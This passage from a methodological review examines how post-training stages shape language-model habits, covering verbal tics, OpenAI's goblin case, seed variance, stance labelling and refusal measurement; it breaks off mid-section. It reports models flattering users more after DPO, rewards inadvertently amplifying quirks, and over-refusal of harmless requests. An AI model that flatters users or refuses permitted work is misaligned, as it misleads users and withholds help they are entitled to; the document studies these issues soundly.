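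Many readers associate chatbots with sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*. For 1,061 Chinese prompts, they collected answers from five commercial models and from 12 open checkpoints with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many times the construction occurred per 10,000 Chinese characters.

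| Source | Rate |
|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.94 |
| Five commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |
| Twelve open checkpoints | 0 to 1.41 |

The commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints had rates below 0.5, so most of them used it less often than people. The comparison with people is rough because the human texts were written for different prompts, but the open and commercial models answered the same prompts as each other.

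In the open series, the construction became more common from the base model to SFT in all five families, and again from SFT to DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The preference data fits this pattern. Preferred answers were 15% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction in Tülu 3's data, and 27% more likely in OLMo 2's.

Peng and colleagues also tested reward models by reversing the order to "Y, not X" and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Among pairs that another language model had rated equal in quality, three of the five reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher in 73% to 78% of cases, excluding ties. This is better evidence of a preference for the construction itself than a word count would be, because the two versions have nearly the same content. One of the other two favoured the reversed order, so the preference isn't universal.

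This evidence makes it plausible that preference tuning contributes to the habit in commercial models, but it doesn't show how much. Rates in the open checkpoints rose from almost nothing and mostly stayed below the human rate, so preference tuning may not be the main cause of a rate of 8.68 elsewhere. The commercial models may have had more preference tuning, stricter reward models or more chatbot text in their training data, and outsiders can't check this because they can't compare the models' training stages.

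The same problem arises with "serendipity", which the two smaller pipelines in Parikh's census never produced in 50 attempts at any stage. Before using an open series to explain a commercial chatbot's habit, researchers should check that the final open model has the habit at a similar rate. If it doesn't, the series can still show which stages make the habit more likely, but it leaves most of the chatbot's habit unexplained.

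## What shows that a stage caused a change?

Comparing the checkpoints before and after a stage shows that a change appeared during that stage, but not whether a particular part of the stage or chance in training caused it. To narrow down the cause, researchers can search the training data for the behaviour, check whether the reward favours it, or retrain with either one part of the stage altered or only the random seed changed.

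### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. These figures come from ordinary traffic rather than fixed prompts, so changes in what users asked could explain part of the rise.

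Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", called for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. The prompt alone could explain some of this difference, since it called for playful language.

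OpenAI then inspected the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the answers could still differ in other ways. Playful answers probably contain more goblins, and OpenAI designed this reward to encourage a playful style, so the audit doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful style. Removing only the creature words and scoring the answers again would help to separate the two.

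OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward for Nerdy answers applied only with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But a second cause that affected all answers, such as another reward that happened to favour creatures, could produce the same pattern.

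GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes a model mention the creatures more often, some of those answers become SFT data, and training on that data increases the mentions further.

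OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

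A habit that begins in one model's reinforcement learning can therefore enter the next model through SFT. Someone comparing GPT-5.5's checkpoints might have found that goblins became common during SFT and wrongly concluded that rewards played no part. The same mistake could happen with open models. The SFT data for OLMo 3's Think line came from two other tuned models, so a habit that appears during that line's SFT may have begun in those models' preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

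OpenAI's evidence is good, but it doesn't include a comparison of two training runs that differ only in the reward. Both runs would start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and seed, but the reward in one would ignore creature words. If goblins in ordinary answers increased only with the original reward, there would be little doubt that the reward caused the increase. OpenAI's fixes don't isolate the reward's effect, because OpenAI changed the reward and filtered the data together. OpenAI also doesn't explain how the Nerdy reward was calculated, so the case isn't evidence that human raters like goblins.

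### Searching the training data

Outsiders can search the data too when a developer publishes it, as Parikh did for "serendipity". Parikh found 395 examples among the 2.15 million in OLMo's SFT data, so the model could have learned the habit there. But that is only about one example in 5,400, and Parikh calls the trace correlational.

A search like this starts from a word the model already overuses, and almost any English word will turn up somewhere in two million examples. Counting comparable words as well would be more informative. If "ephemeral" or "lantern" were just as common in the data but the model rarely chose them, frequency alone couldn't explain why it overuses "serendipity". The word's role in the examples, such as its frequent appearance as a "random" word, might matter more.

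The direct test is to delete the 395 examples, repeat SFT and ask the model to pick a word. A second run should delete 395 random examples instead, to show how much the answers change when unrelated data is removed. If "serendipity" disappeared only in the first run, and did so with several seeds, the examples deleted in that run would be a cause. If it still appeared, the base model's own tendencies would be a better explanation.

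A keyword search of the training data can also miss a cause completely, because the data can pass on a habit without containing examples of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of Llama models to side with opposite groups in American opinion surveys, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each model then answered 5,000 questions from a standard task, such as maths word problems, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' leanings, although their training data contained no explicit opinion questions. This happened with all three tasks and all three of the smaller base models.

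### Changing the dose

If something in the training data causes a behaviour, changing its amount should change the behaviour. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this with formatting. They removed examples with bold type or lists from a set of preference pairs, then added back a small number in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting. The table shows how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher.

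| Added pairs | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so at most about 500 pairs (0.7%) were enough to give the reward model a strong preference for bold type. The effect wasn't proportional to the amount of this data. Most of the increase for lists came with the first 0.14%, while most of the increase for bold came between 0.35% and 0.70%. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the first increase for bold could be noise, but the larger ones couldn't. A type of example can therefore be very rare in the data and still matter, which is one reason not to dismiss the 395 "serendipity" examples.

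Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO. Their starting model, an instruct version of Llama 3, already used a lot of bold type and lists. DPO increased the formatting with every reward model, even the one trained without the added pairs, so comparing the model before and after DPO would overstate the effect of the added pairs. The right comparison is between a DPO run with the altered reward model and one with the unaltered reward model. The added pairs still had an effect in that comparison, since the reward model with extra bold examples led to more bold type.

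The attempt to remove the bias shows how hard it can be to change only one thing. Deleting every pair that contained the formatting brought the reward model's preferences close to 50%, but it also removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at judging answers. A change in the tuned model's writing could then come from the missing formatting or from the smaller dataset.

Liu and colleagues instead built 11 sets of survey answers, varying the share that reflected one group's majority view from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models on them in five ways. On questions that the training had covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training answers reflected one group's view, the model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions where it gave either group's answer. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the training with two more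 seeds.

The exaggeration was smallest when DPO came before GRPO and much larger when it came after. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

The starting checkpoint mattered too. The researchers prepared 11 Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them close to an even split, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them near where they had started. If DPO barely changes a habit, the reason may only be that DPO is bad at removing existing habits.

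### Changing the data or the method

Other retraining studies swap a whole dataset or training method instead of varying an amount. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two SFT datasets and measured the positions they took on contested topics. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised that share by 1 point and the share supporting immigration by 15. Since the base model was the same, the choice of dataset must explain most of the gap. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers, so neutrality may be another habit that a model learned from an earlier chatbot.

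Bhatia and colleagues also tested an explanation for why preference tuning often changes positions so little. In common preference datasets, the better and worse answers tend to take similar positions, so training on them does little to favour either side. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in position, preference tuning did move the models, by amounts that depended on the algorithm. A weak effect of DPO in a released series may therefore be due to the preference data rather than to DPO itself. Even on the ordinary data, the changes were not always small. DPO moved positions on three topics by at most 13 points, but a related method called SimPO raised support on climate change by 27.

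In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method, which comparing public base–instruct pairs can't do. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO, keeping the base model and the way they built the data fixed. For each method, they tried both to increase and to reduce repetition and flattery. They measured how much the internal structures linked to each behaviour still overlapped with those of the base model. The overlap averaged 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT, where 1 means no change, and DPO after SFT didn't restore the original structures.

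This is much stronger evidence of a difference between the methods than a public pair could give. It still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, because a step of SFT and a step of DPO aren't equal amounts of training. Matching the runs by how much the behaviour changed would be fairer. The result also concerns the network's internal structures, so it can't show which method would change a word's frequency more.

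Swapping instruction datasets between base models can separate the influence of the data from that of the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo and T5, separately on each model's instruction dataset, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 human-like biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a standard measure of how well the models formed groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the influence of the base model may not come from pretraining data alone.

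### One released pair is one training run

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Developers who release an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint usually release the result of only one seed for each. Sampling a million answers would measure the behaviour of those two checkpoints very precisely, but it wouldn't show what the same recipe would have produced with another seed.

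*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures this directly. The study repeated the same fine-tuning with only the seed changed, and the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars for sampling would suggest. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a more striking case, in which three runs with each of two rewards gave these values on a measure called behavioural dependence:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
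|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

Each run's effect was statistically significant, but the accuracy reward's effect changed sign between runs. The averages differ by 0.056, only about one standard error as estimated from the variation between runs. A researcher with only the second run of each would have reported a difference of 0.18 and probably attributed it to the reward.

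Pretraining also introduces random variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models with the same data and safety training differed far more in which requests they refused when they came from different pretraining runs than when only the tuning seed differed.

Single releases can still be useful evidence despite seed variation. If "underscore" becomes 29 times as common, as it did between the two Llama models, a different seed is unlikely to reverse the change. Small differences are more doubtful, and so are rankings of words that changed by similar amounts. The null test described earlier can't detect seed variation because it compares two samples from one checkpoint. The equivalent test for training compares two checkpoints that differ only in their seeds, and any words it flags can change by chance during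 training.

### A design that separates seeds from stages

To find out whether DPO raises the frequency of a word, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train several SFT checkpoints from one base model, changing only the seed.
2. Apply the same DPO recipe to each of them, again with a different seed for each.
3. Give every checkpoint the same prompts and decoding settings.
4. For each run, calculate the base-2 logarithm of the word's rate after DPO divided by its rate after SFT.
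5. Test whether the average of these values differs from zero, using the variation between runs as the error.

Comparing each DPO checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint it was trained from keeps differences between SFT runs from being mistaken for effects of DPO. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes this comparison across five seeds to test whether DPO improves a model's explanations of its internal activity. The gains differed between seeds by much less than the average gain, so one lucky run can't explain them.

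Suppose five DPO runs give base-2 log ratios of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.6 for the frequency of some word. The average is 0.6, a rise of about 50%. The standard error is 0.22, and with five runs the 95% interval is about zero to 1.2, so DPO may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the word's frequency. Someone with a single released pair could have seen anything from a 2.3-fold rise to a 7% fall.

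More prompts won't solve this. With K runs and N prompts, the variance of the average is roughly

V(runs)/K + V(prompts)/N + V(rest)/(K × N)

where V(runs) is the variance of the true effect between training runs, V(prompts) is its variance between prompts, and V(rest) covers everything else, including the randomness of individual answers. A released pair has K = 1, so the first term stays the same however many prompts the researcher adds. It also can't be estimated from one run. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of repeated training runs of the language model BERT, introduced a bootstrap for this situation. It resamples the seeds and the test items together, so that the error bars reflect both.

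These steps measure the effect of the whole DPO stage. To test one part of the stage, the researcher runs DPO a second time from each SFT checkpoint, with the same seed and only that part changed. For a suspect word, the researcher could replace it with a synonym in the preferred answers while keeping the number of pairs the same. If the word becomes more common in the original runs but not in the altered ones, its presence in the preferred answers caused the increase. If it increases equally in both, something else in the stage caused the increase.

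The full design takes a lot of compute, but outsiders can run a smaller version on a model series with released data, such as OLMo. They can start from the released SFT checkpoint and repeat only DPO with five or six seeds. This shows how much chance in the DPO stage affects the results, but only for that SFT checkpoint. To say what the recipe does in general, they would also need to vary the SFT seed and, ideally, use base models from several pretraining runs.

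## Can the comparison be extended to stances?

Researchers can also compare checkpoints by stance, meaning the position an answer takes on a contested question. The steps are the same as for words, except that a simple program can't count stances. Each answer needs a label, which usually comes from a classifier or another language model.

Bhatia and colleagues took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. For example, if average support rises from 30% to 45%, neutrality falls from 50% to 35% and opposition stays at 20%, the answers have shifted 15 points from neutrality to support.

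### Why word counts are a poor substitute

Opponents in a dispute use many of the same words. "Border controls protect workers" and "border controls don't protect workers" take opposite positions, but counting words would show almost no difference between them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that left-leaning and right-leaning documents overlapped heavily in their topics, including climate protection and relations with China. Some topics did appear mostly on one side, such as gun laws on the right. But a tuned model may mention guns more often without taking a more right-leaning stance.

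Hedging is also a poor guide to neutrality. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, read 100 answers in which models had not picked one of the options in a political questionnaire. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and argued for only one side in 22, so it must have done both in at least 17. If tuning added such a disclaimer to every answer, hedging words would become far more common even if the arguments favoured the same side as before.

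### How labelling errors create a false shift

A labeller's sensitivity to support is the share of supportive answers that it labels as supportive. Its specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as not supportive. The measured share of support is

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Suppose 40% of answers support a policy both before and after tuning. The labeller misses some support in the base model's rambling text and mistakes some of the tuned model's politeness for support:

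| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| True support | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Measured support | 31% | 44% |

Support seems to rise by 13 points although nothing has changed. Someone who checked the labels on both sets of answers together would find 88.5% of them correct, a figure that would reassure most readers.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a similar problem when comparing prompts rather than checkpoints. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made unsupported claims about them. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. A separate rater put the difference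 at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The size of the difference therefore depends on the labeller. Because the second rater was also a language model, the result doesn't show which labeller was right.

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula above removes the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening:

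true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.26/0.65 for the base model and 0.34/0.85 for the tuned model, both equal to 40%. The correction works only with each checkpoint's own error rates. With the average rates (82.5% and 92.5%), the estimates would be 31% and 49%, and the false shift would grow from 13 points to 17. With three possible stances, the correction needs a table showing how often answers with each true stance receive each label.

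### What a hand-labelled subsample can do

Researchers have to estimate the error rates by hand-labelling a random subsample of each checkpoint's answers. The labellers shouldn't know which checkpoint produced an answer, although base models' text is often easy to recognise. Labelling both checkpoints' answers to the same prompts also helps, because researchers can then check the difference between them directly.

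A small subsample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the example above, suppose people label 200 random answers from each checkpoint and the automatic labeller labels an unlimited number. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected difference would have a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The hand labels alone would give about ±10, so this labeller adds little precision. Crayton had only 48 calibration answers per prompt condition. For another pair of prompts, the correction reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

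*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates a judge's continuous scores instead of its yes-or-no labels and reports intervals about nine times narrower. But the yes-or-no correction is safer when the mix of true labels differs between the hand-labelled sample and the full set. That would happen if researchers calibrated the judge on one checkpoint and applied it to another whose stances had changed.

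Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 92 of them. If 8% of labels were wrong at every checkpoint, the errors could create a false shift of at most 16 points, and only if all the errors at one checkpoint raised the measured share of a stance and all those at the other lowered it. The 38-point rise in neutrality after SFT on WildChat is well above that limit, but many of the shifts they found after preference tuning are not. Errors are less likely to differ, though, between two tuned checkpoints that write in a similar style.

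### Surveys and open answers

Multiple-choice surveys avoid the labelling problem. They also suit base models, because a researcher can read the probability of each option without needing the model to write a usable answer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends them as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires.

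However, forcing a choice can change the answer. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which has four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Without an instruction to choose, four models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%.

For two models, the researchers compared forced choices with open answers, such as blog posts, that also had to take a clear stance. In the open answers, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. This suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees, whatever the politics of the proposition.

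Open answers were not very stable either. Across ten wordings of the request, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions in the multiple-choice format and on 13 in the open format. Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested, including GPT-5, changed its stance at least once when the researchers paraphrased a question. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), few neutral answers stayed neutral across prompting methods.

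A forced choice is especially risky for comparing checkpoints because it hides whether the model takes a side at all, which is one of the main things tuning can change. Suppose a base model supports a policy in half its answers and opposes it in the other half. After tuning, it stays neutral 90% of the time and supports the policy in the rest. A forced-choice survey might show support rising from 50% to 100%, even though support in open answers fell from 50% to 10%.

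Open answers should therefore be the main evidence about what users will read, with a survey as a second measure. Both should word each question in several ways, and the survey should also vary the order of the options. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of flattery across training stages, traced one apparent asymmetry to the letters labelling the options.

### Opinions before and after tuning

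Early studies compared base models with tuned ones. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. They scored how closely each model's probabilities for the answer options matched different groups' answers, with 1 being a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 for conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721.

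They describe this as a shift towards liberals, in line with earlier findings by Perez and colleagues (2022) that models tuned on human feedback often lean left. But the tuned model matched both groups less well than the base model did, and its match with conservatives fell further. One reason is that its answers had narrowed so much that it typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, while real liberals disagree with one another. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, and public descriptions of how the companies trained these models were incomplete.

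### Does SFT or preference tuning set the stance?

Bhatia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and it mostly points to SFT as the source of models' stances. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. In the smallest Llama model, neutrality on immigration was near its peak after only 9% of SFT on WildChat. The models also moved towards the stances in their training data. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral. Training on Alpaca made models more supportive, and 67% of its related examples were supportive.

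Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on standard data causes little or no change, but their figures for UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, suggest a somewhat larger effect. The table shows the change in points for support, neutrality and opposition, in that order. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for RLHF.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
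| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

Answers became less neutral in all nine cases. Although all three methods used the same dataset, PPO and SimPO turned the neutral answers on immigration and climate change into support, while DPO turned most of them into opposition. Chance in training could explain some of this, but the difference is still a reason not to treat preference tuning as a single cause that always shifts stances in the same direction.

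The algorithm also mattered in the researchers' artificial dataset, where the two answers in each pair took opposite positions. When the supportive answers were the preferred ones, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO didn't change it.

A neutral question can also miss an effect of preference tuning, because a training stage could leave a model's default position unchanged while making the model much more likely to adopt the user's. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much more a model agrees with a position when the user states it as their own. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, this difference rose from 19 to 42 points at DPO.

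### Political content in the training data

Ceron and colleagues looked for the origin of political stances by classifying samples of the data for OLMo 3:

| Training data | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The tuning data contained less politics than the pretraining data but leaned further left. The researchers tested the checkpoints on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across 72 versions of the prompt. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, every checkpoint leaned in the same direction as the base model, and only the strength varied. This suggests that the direction was set in pretraining. The base model's stances were weaker, but base models are worse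 at following instructions, so a stronger stance after supervised fine-tuning may partly reflect clearer answers.

Each checkpoint's stances correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.96) with those in the training data for its own stage. These correlations can't show which stage produced the stances, because the datasets all lean the same way on every issue. A checkpoint's stances would probably correlate almost as well with data it wasn't trained on. Comparing each checkpoint with the other stages' datasets would show whether it matches its own stage's data more closely.

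The classifier's errors add uncertainty. On a test set of news articles, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true left-leaning majority may be larger than the table suggests. Its published scores also imply that it labelled about 8% of the articles that weren't left-leaning as left-leaning. It labelled only 3.8% of all documents in the main pretraining data as left-leaning, so the error rates from news articles don't carry over to web pages, and they may not carry over to chat data either. The researchers also tested the classifier on 200 pretraining documents, where it did better, but a comparison between stages needs a similar check on the SFT and DPO data.

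### Moving, narrowing or staying neutral

A single average score can hide what tuning did. If support counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1, a model that supports a policy half the time and opposes it half the time gets the same score, zero, as one that is always neutral. Studies should report the shares of supportive, neutral and opposing answers, and how often repeated answers to the same prompt differ in stance.

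Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training on one side of an issue can move and narrow a model's stances. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six cultural divides, such as individualism versus collectivism. Early in SFT, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out.

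With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the opposing side when told to. DPO and RLHF had similar effects. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in open-ended answers, so the two formats can give different results for when a view disappears. The training data was entirely one-sided, so these results show what each method can do but are not an estimate of its effect in a normal pipeline.

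Results from released checkpoints are less clear. On prompts about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that OLMo 3's Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety of meaning. But its answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, according to a model that tests whether one text follows from another. In the Instruct line, agreement was more common than contradiction, so the range of positions it expressed had probably narrowed too. The Think model's contradictions could mean that it still expressed several viewpoints, or only that it was inconsistent.

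Tuning can therefore shift a model's stances, narrow their range or make the model more neutral. The contrast between WildChat and Alpaca shows that the effect depends heavily on the tuning data.

### Letting a model describe the differences

Stance studies can find changes only on the topics they include. A more exploratory method is to have a language model read two sets of answers and describe how they differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, do this in four steps:

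1. GPT-4o reads two models' answers to 20 prompts, five prompts at a time, and proposes differences such as "formal or friendly".
2. Two other language models compare the answers to a separate set of prompts and score each pair +1, 0 or −1 for each proposed difference. They see each pair in both orders, and a judgement that depends on the order counts as a tie.
3. The system drops a proposal if the judges barely agree with each other (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if its average score is below 0.05.
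4. GPT-4o looks for further differences in the pairs that the surviving proposals fail to tell apart.

On real users' prompts, the method found that Llama 3 70B gave controversial answers more readily than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which commented more on ethics and limitations. In the comparison with GPT-4, the proposed differences were enough to identify which model had written which answer in 80% of new cases. The method can miss differences that require outside knowledge to detect. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 with human writers, it missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts, which human readers had noticed.

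Testing the proposals on new prompts is essential because the proposer looks for patterns in a handful of answers. If two models don't differ on some trait and there are no ties, the same model will show more of it in all five pairs of a batch about 6% of the time. Among 100 such traits, about six would look perfectly consistent, and a fluent description could make any of them convincing. The 0.05 threshold isn't strict enough to rule these out. With 100 new prompts, a trait on which the models don't differ would pass in the proposed direction about 31% of the time, so the surviving proposals also need a significance test corrected for the number tested.

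*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the proposer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each feature, the method subtracts the share of documents in which it is active in one set from the share in the other, much like the text dispersion measure for words. It found larger differences than two methods based on language models, at a lower cost. Because the method compares thousands of features, the largest difference in one sample will often be exaggerated, so it also needs to be checked on new answers.

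Either method could produce a hypothesis such as "the DPO checkpoint takes sides more often than the SFT checkpoint". To test it, researchers would still need to label the stances of new answers from both checkpoints and hand-label a subsample from each.

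## Can the comparison be extended to refusals?

Researchers can compare how often checkpoints refuse requests, using the same steps as for words and stances. A refusal is an answer that declines the request. A partially compliant answer gives only some of the requested help, or declines and then helps anyway. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, often because it resembles a harmful one.

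Partial compliance can be common. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies models that should refuse a question about an image if the image doesn't contain the answer. After tuning, 33% of one model's responses contained both a refusal and an answer.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

A base model may ramble, repeat the request or add more questions, which is neither refusing nor complying. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 harmful requests:

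| | Refuses | Complies | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Tuned | 75 | 20 | 5 |

With only two categories, the apparent effect of tuning depends on where the "neither" answers go:

| Treatment of "neither" | Base refusal rate | Tuned refusal rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As compliance | 20% | 75% | +55 points |
| As refusal | 85% | 80% | −5 points |
| Left out | 57% | 79% | +22 points |

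Published studies differ on how to score answers that neither clearly refuse nor give substantive help. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives substantive help with the harmful request, so rambling counts as safe. One of the scoring rules in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts any answer that "does not clearly refuse" as compliance.

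The choice also matters for some tuned models. In tests by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer for only 765 of 1,200 harmful prompts. Of those answers, 140 were unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answers but 11.7% of the prompts. The researchers use the higher figure because a missing answer isn't a refusal.

### Phrase matching and model judges

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten such patterns. They then labelled the answers with WildGuard, a classifier that judges refusal by meaning. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of answers, but the estimated effects could still differ. On one set of prompts, the difference between two models' drops in refusal rate during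 DPO was 3.1 points by phrase matching and 1.4 by WildGuard.

This check covered only models that had been through SFT, which tend to refuse in stock phrases. In a base model's text, phrase matching could miss a blunt "No" or count a fictional character's "I'm sorry" as a refusal. It can also count an answer that apologises and then complies.

Model judges handle unusual wording better, but their standards for compliance differ. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues' judge classified 12.2% of the answers from the DPO checkpoint in OLMo 3's Think line as harmful help, while SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 46.3% that way. Harmful help became more common at DPO by both judges' measures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the rates.

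Judges can also disagree about the direction of a change. In one comparison in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a safety measure lowered the rate of harmful answers from 51.7% to 42.7% according to one judge, but raised it from 66.0% to 69.0% according to WildGuard. The paper notes that the choice of judge matters most when the text is less fluent, which is a particular concern for base models. Researchers should therefore hand-label answers from each checkpoint and correct for the judge's errors, as with stances.

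### Comparing answers to the same prompts

If both checkpoints receive the same prompts, a table can show how each outcome changed. For the two invented models, it might look like this:

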